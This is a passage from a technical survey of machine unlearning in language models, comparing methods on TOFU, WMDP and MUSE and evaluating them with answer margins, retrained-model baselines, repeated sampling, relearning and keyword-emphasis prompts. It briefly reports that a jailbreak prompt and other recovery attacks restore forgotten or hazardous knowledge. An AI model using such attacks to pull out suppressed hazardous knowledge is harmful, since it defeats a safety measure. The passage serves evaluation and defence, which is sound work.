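If BS-S used gradient ascent on fresh samples from the unmodified distribution, the extra term would have no effect on average. Sampling at a low temperature avoids this by picking likely responses more often than the model normally would. BS-S can also avoid it by drawing the samples once before training, so that the loss pushes the model further from its original answers as it changes.

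On the 10 per cent TOFU split, both methods used a retain term. The forgetting score combines four memorization measures, and the aggregate score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility.

| Method | Forgetting, 1B | Utility, 1B | Aggregate, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 8B | Aggregate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
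| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The models are Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. NPO's forgetting scores already matched those of the retrained models, so BS-S mainly improved utility, and it barely improved the 8B model. Its lead was larger on the 5 per cent split, where the 8B aggregate score rose from 0.53 to 0.60, again mostly through utility. On WMDP, BS-S lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 0.26, about the level of guessing, and kept MMLU accuracy at 0.54, compared with 0.44 for NPO.

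These scores are weak evidence of whether bootstrapping removes paraphrases, and the log-probability curves are better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the likely alternative answers fell steadily under BS-T and BS-S, without the early rise that occurs under gradient ascent and NPO. The curves don't show which responses gained that probability.

A language-model judge also gave the bootstrapped models higher "similarity" scores than the baselines. Li and colleagues count this as a success, but the judge's instructions define the top score as an answer identical in meaning to the forgotten one, so the result may count against their method.

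### What each destination leaves behind

Proportional sharing changes the output distribution least, but it passes probability to any competing token that expresses the same fact. If a lower-case "historical" received most of that probability, a reader would see the same answer. The inverted hinge loss is riskier because it moves all of the probability to the runner-up, even when that token expresses the same fact.

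Flattening keeps any single competing token from taking most of the probability, but it can make forgotten text unusually unlikely. Zhai and colleagues measured this with membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's predictions whether it trained on a text. Their score is the chance that a forget example looks more like training data than a comparable unseen one does. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.00 before unlearning, 0.36 in the retrained model and 0.14 after prefix-aware unlearning. An observer could therefore pick out many of the forgotten texts because the model gives them lower probability than ordinary unseen text. Low scores can also have other causes, since NPO scored 0.17 in Llama-2-7B, slightly below the 0.18 for prefix-aware unlearning.

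Training on replacement text produces the most natural answers, but it gives the weakest evidence that the old fact is gone. The model learns new answers to a certain kind of question, and prompts that those answers don't cover may still retrieve the fact. Only trying to recover the fact can test this, and few of these papers report such an attempt.

Jiang and colleagues prompted unlearned models with opening passages of various lengths from the forgotten code and measured how similar their continuations were to the original. The similarity was about 0.05 for PROD and exceeded 0.3 for every other method. All the models tested had kept at least 60 per cent of their coding ability, so general damage is unlikely to explain PROD's low score. But the main evaluation also prompts with the first half of a file, so this attack tests behaviour close to what training had already suppressed.

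*ReLearn* includes two tests on KnowUnDo. Storing the weights in a less precise number format reduced the forgetting rate by 9.7 per cent for gradient ascent and 18.2 per cent for NPO, so some of their forgetting depended on very small weight changes. A jailbreak prompt, designed to bypass a model's restrictions, reduced the rate by 5.0 per cent for gradient ascent and 9.1 per cent for NPO. The rate for models trained on replacement answers rose slightly in both tests.

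Zhai and colleagues tested for traces of the forgotten text but did not try to recover it. The main evaluations of the inverted hinge loss, CE-U, MASC, label-smoothed ascent and bootstrapping also measured outputs, likelihoods and retained abilities, and did not include a recovery attack. RWKU, one of the benchmarks used for Unilogit, includes adversarial prompts, but the average forget score that Vasilev and colleagues plot does not show how Unilogit did on those prompts.

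The recovery tests for PROD and *ReLearn* involved no further training, so neither result shows that the forgotten content would take as long to relearn as it would in a retrained model.

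## Tests that tell redistribution from removal

A model can score low on the forgotten answer because it has lost the fact or because it has only moved probability to other tokens. Li and colleagues found near-zero probability and ROUGE-L for a model that wrote only "always". They also found low scores for a model that still named the right language but worded its answer differently.

ROUGE-L can also miss a correct answer because of a trivial difference in wording. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the reference answer was "100gigabytes" and the model's answer, "100GB", scored zero. Of the answers that the paper's language-model judge accepted as correct, 37.5 per cent scored below 20 out of 100 on ROUGE-L.

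An unlearned model should give the forgotten answers about the same probability as a model retrained without them, and that probability may not be very low. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports the average probability of informative tokens in TOFU's forget answers, using Llama 3.2 1B. It was about 0.95 in the original model and between 0.38 and 0.42 in the retrained ones. Gradient ascent left it too high when forgetting 10 per cent of the authors (0.58) and too low when forgetting 5 per cent (0.31) or 1 per cent (0.34).

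### Reading one answer position

A better check starts by listing the most likely tokens at each answer position under teacher forcing, and the forget token's rank among them. Entropy and the answer margin then summarize the distribution. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, is high when many tokens share the probability and near zero when one token has almost all of it. The answer margin is the forget token's log-probability minus that of its strongest competitor, so it is positive only if the forget token ranks first.

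The table gives invented probabilities for the position where a model names Carmen Montenegro's genre. All three unlearned models give "Historical" a probability of 0.01.

| | Original | Retrained | Unlearned, one rival | Unlearned, even spread | Unlearned, repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (forget token) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Romance | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
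| Crime | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Science | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| always | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.98 |
| Rank of "Historical" | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.42 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| Answer margin (nats) | +2.7 | −1.3 | −4.6 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Distance from retrained (nats) | 3.6 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 17.8 |

The margin is −4.6 whether the winning token is "Romance" or "always", so only the token list distinguishes a close alternative from a collapse. The rank also helps, because it shows that the correct genre, "Historical", is still ahead of every other genre in the model that repeats "always". If a user blocked the word "always", "Historical" would have a probability of one half.

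The list of tokens should cover the whole vocabulary. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of 12 methods, suggests that some of them damage generated text in ways that multiple-choice accuracy does not detect. This accuracy depends only on the relative scores of the answer options, so it can look normal even when an unrelated token is far more likely than any of them.

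A test should also check each token position separately, because an average over the answer can hide the one position where the probability moved. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared predictions before and after unlearning on 300 questions about Stephen King. The change was concentrated on the first token of each fact, and later tokens were largely unaffected. This makes sense under teacher forcing, because "King" is already easy to predict when the model is given "Stephen".

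### Comparing with a retrained model

Interpreting these numbers requires the same measurements from a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. In the invented example, low entropy is evidence against removal only because the retrained model is unsure about the genre. Where grammar allows only one word, both models should have low entropy.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, extend the comparison to whole answers. They sample 100 answers per question and compute

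$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{retrained}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{retrained}}(a)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(a)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{unlearned}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(a)}{p_{\text{retrained}}(a)}\right]$$

This measure is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and the last row of the table gives its value at a single position. On TOFU, many of the models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, DPO or the inverted hinge loss ended up further from the retrained model than the original model was. The measure has no upper limit and penalizes collapse very heavily (17.8 in the invented example, against 3.6 for the original model), so a large value alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

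They also found that TOFU's comparison with a retrained model depends on the choice of reference answers. After gradient ascent on 1 per cent of the authors, forget quality in Llama 3.1 8B improved from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, yet the model still reproduced forgotten answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was about $10^{-31}$. Even $10^{-5}$ is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the model still failed the benchmark's test, but the improvement could have misled someone comparing methods by how much they raised forget quality.

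The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that outside small benchmarks, there is usually no retrained model to compare with, so evaluations rely on proxies. Yoon and colleagues accept a proxy if researchers name it and use the best one they can get. They add that unlearning shouldn't suppress an ability that the reference model has.

### Sampling many answers

Teacher forcing scores only the original wording, so the next check is to read answers that the model writes itself. One answer per question isn't enough, because a model may reveal a fact only rarely. If it does so in 2 per cent of its answers, a sample of 64 will contain the fact at least once about 73 per cent of the time.

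*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the score rose sharply with $k$ for almost every method tested. The paper also explains that a small remaining probability matters because once a model samples the first token of a forgotten fact, the rest of its tokens become very likely.

One of their questions is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO wrote irrelevant text when they always took the most likely token. Each model produced the right number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. But so did the retrained model, presumably because 669 is a natural guess when the old number is 666. The fair test is therefore whether an unlearned model reveals more than a retrained model with the same number of samples.

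### How fast the knowledge returns

A model can match a retrained one in everything it writes and still hold the information, as the quick relearning in Lee, Foote and colleagues' Korean experiment showed. Relearning speed is the last check for this reason. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small amount of data and measures how much forgotten material comes back that the data did not contain. (Copying the original model's activations into late layers, as Hong and colleagues did, is less useful here, since the copied values may carry the answer with them.)

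The retrained model should get the same fine-tuning, because it also learns from the examples. Only the difference in learning speed between the two models is evidence of stored knowledge.

The result depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two kinds of harmless text: texts on the same topic as the forgotten TOFU answers, and texts with similar sentence structure. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long training on the topical texts recovered nothing, while a few updates on the structurally similar texts restored the forgotten keywords. A tester who used only the topical texts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

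Scoring can also miss partial recovery. In an example from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a relearned model produced the title "The Whispering Heart" instead of the forgotten "The Whisper of Hearts". The paper does not count this as a recovery, but an untrained model would be unlikely to come so close by chance.

### The answer margin in fourteen methods

In July 2026, Yin and colleagues combined the answer margin, comparison with a retrained model, and relearning in one study. For each forget example, they compute the margin at the answer position where the model's entropy is highest, then average over the examples. Averaging over all positions would include many easy words that even a retrained model predicts confidently. But they choose the position separately for each model, so they may be comparing an unlearned and a retrained model at different words.

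They tested fourteen methods on the 10 per cent TOFU split with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin was higher than in the retrained model, a pattern they call the margin cliff. The table shows five of the methods. UNDIAL trains the model to match its original predictions, but with the forget token's logit lowered by a fixed amount.

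| Average answer margin (nats) | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| Gradient difference | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| RMU | −1.22 | −1.66 | −3.62 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| UNDIAL | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.47 |

After NPO, the forget token is no longer the most likely token, but its gap to the strongest competitor is much smaller than in a retrained model that never saw the answer. At 1B, the competitor is typically about 8 times as likely as the forget token after NPO, compared with about 55 times in the retrained model.

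The exception is the 8B model unlearned with gradient difference, which had broken down. A margin below the retrained model's can therefore mean damage instead of forgetting. The measure also separates methods less well on other text. On MUSE News, eleven of thirteen methods ended within 1.1 nats of the retrained model.

Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on twenty forget examples and tested it on the rest. For the 1B models, ROUGE-L on these remaining examples averaged 0.41 across the fourteen methods, ranging from 0.34 for a variant of NPO to 0.58 for the method that had forgotten least. Before fine-tuning, a model unlearned with gradient difference gave the wrong name, "Chen Wei", for one of the invented authors. Afterwards, it reproduced the original answer word for word, including the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

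This is good evidence that the methods don't remove everything, but it's hard to say how much remains. The twenty examples and the test questions can be about the same author. With 20 questions each on 20 authors, a random choice of twenty would include another question about the same author as a given test question roughly 60 per cent of the time. Stock phrasing can also raise ROUGE-L scores, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had trained on any of the authors. Yin and colleagues mainly compare recovery with the original model's level, but a retrained model fine-tuned on the same twenty examples would be a more useful baseline.

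Models with higher margins show more recovery, with a reported rank correlation of 0.91 at 1B. That figure pools the fourteen unlearned models with fourteen versions trained further to lower their margins, so it largely reflects the difference between the two groups. Among the fourteen original models alone, the rank correlation calculated from the published numbers is about 0.60. The margin is still a useful warning sign, but the pooled figure overstates how well it predicts recovery.

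### Why training may stop too early

The proposed explanation starts with losses that push a token down less as its probability falls. Forget and retain texts share a lot of language (on TOFU, about 44 per cent of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set), so lowering a forget token's probability tends to raise the retain loss, and the retain term pulls the token back up. As the forget push weakens, even a weak pull can balance it, and training then stops making progress while the forget token is still close to the competing tokens.

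NPO fits this description, but its weight depends on the probability of the whole response. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one token's probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.01 and the others don't change, the weight is still 0.77. So the balance can arise only after many tokens in the answer have lost probability.

One step of the argument is a proof. No competitor can have more than the probability that the forget token lacks, so at any position

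$$m \geq \log \frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}$$

where $m$ is the margin and the right-hand side is the forget token's log-odds. If the average log-odds stay above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must too.

Yin and colleagues assume the other step, that the retain term keeps the log-odds above some floor when training settles. This is plausible for losses whose forgetting push fades, because the retain term can balance the weakened push, though Yin and colleagues don't derive a value for the floor. The push doesn't fade this way for gradient difference, RMU, UNDIAL and one other method, so for these the floor is purely an assumption. Gradient difference still stopped above the retrained margin at 1B and 3B, so a fading push can't fully explain why methods stop there.

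The measured log-odds were high enough to guarantee the result in 34 of the 42 cases. But this only confirms that the margins are high, which is already clear from the margins themselves. To test the cause, an experimenter would have to vary the retain weight or the overlap between the two sets and see whether the stopping point moves as predicted.

### Pushing the margin further

The remedy, margin calibration, is a short extra round of training for a model that has already gone through unlearning. It adds this loss, averaged over answer tokens:

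$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 + e^{\kappa (m - m_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

Here $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the retrained model's margin for the same token and $\kappa$ is 5. The push on the margin is close to full strength when $m$ is well above the target, no matter how unlikely the token has become, and almost disappears when $m$ is one nat below the target. A second term keeps the model's predictions on general instructions close to the retrained model's.

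| Average over 14 methods, 1B | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L after relearning from twenty examples | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Utility, as tabulated | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Utility, both measured with the same evaluator | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Relearning recovered less for all fourteen methods, but the side effects are severe. The scores in the drop from 0.44 to 0.11 come from two different evaluation programs, but the drop is still more than half when the same program is used for both. General knowledge held up better in larger models. At 3B and 8B, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.03 of its previous level for eleven of the fourteen methods, whereas at 1B three models fell almost to chance.

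On average, calibration also went far past its target. At 1B, margins ended a mean of 31 nats below the retrained model's, with individual methods ranging from 96 nats below it to 1.8 nats above it for UNDIAL, the only method that stayed above. Part of the overshoot is probably due to the method's own unlearning loss, which keeps running during calibration. The low recovery score may therefore reflect damage as well as removal. In the same tests, one model unlearned with plain gradient ascent scored only 0.04 after relearning, which is better than calibration, but its utility was zero. Relearning scores, like margins, need to be reported with a utility score.

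One version of calibration uses the original model's margins as the target, so it needs no retrained model during training. It reached 0.20 on the relearning test, with utility at 0.07. Judging whether the calibration had gone far enough still required the retrained model.

### Emphasizing keywords in the prompt

Relearning changes the weights, so some of what returns could be newly learned. Zhang, Qian and colleagues avoided this by changing only the prompt. They measured each word's influence on the original model's correct answer by removing the word from the question and recording the change in the answer's log-probability. Then they asked the unlearned model the same question, adding an instruction that told it to concentrate on the most influential words but did not contain the answer.

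They tested six methods: gradient ascent and NPO (each with two kinds of retain term), RMU, and a method that subtracts a weight change learned from the forget text. The models always produced the most likely next token. The table shows the share of apparently forgotten answers that came back, compared with a baseline that samples several answers to the plain question.

| Forgotten material | Keywords emphasized | Repeated sampling |
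|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 51.2% | 33.8% |
| Harry Potter books | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 54.4% | 31.3% |

In these cases, a small change of context made the forgotten answer the model's top-ranked answer again. On the news questions, emphasis recovered about 70 per cent of the answers after NPO, 28 to 39 per cent after gradient ascent with a retain term, and 10 per cent after RMU.

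Zhang, Qian and colleagues gave the model several chances at each question by trying different sets of keywords. They report no retrained model for comparison. WMDP questions have four options each, so several attempts could often produce the right answer by chance. Most of the news and book questions are open-ended and harder to guess, so the recoveries there are better evidence that the weights still held the answers.
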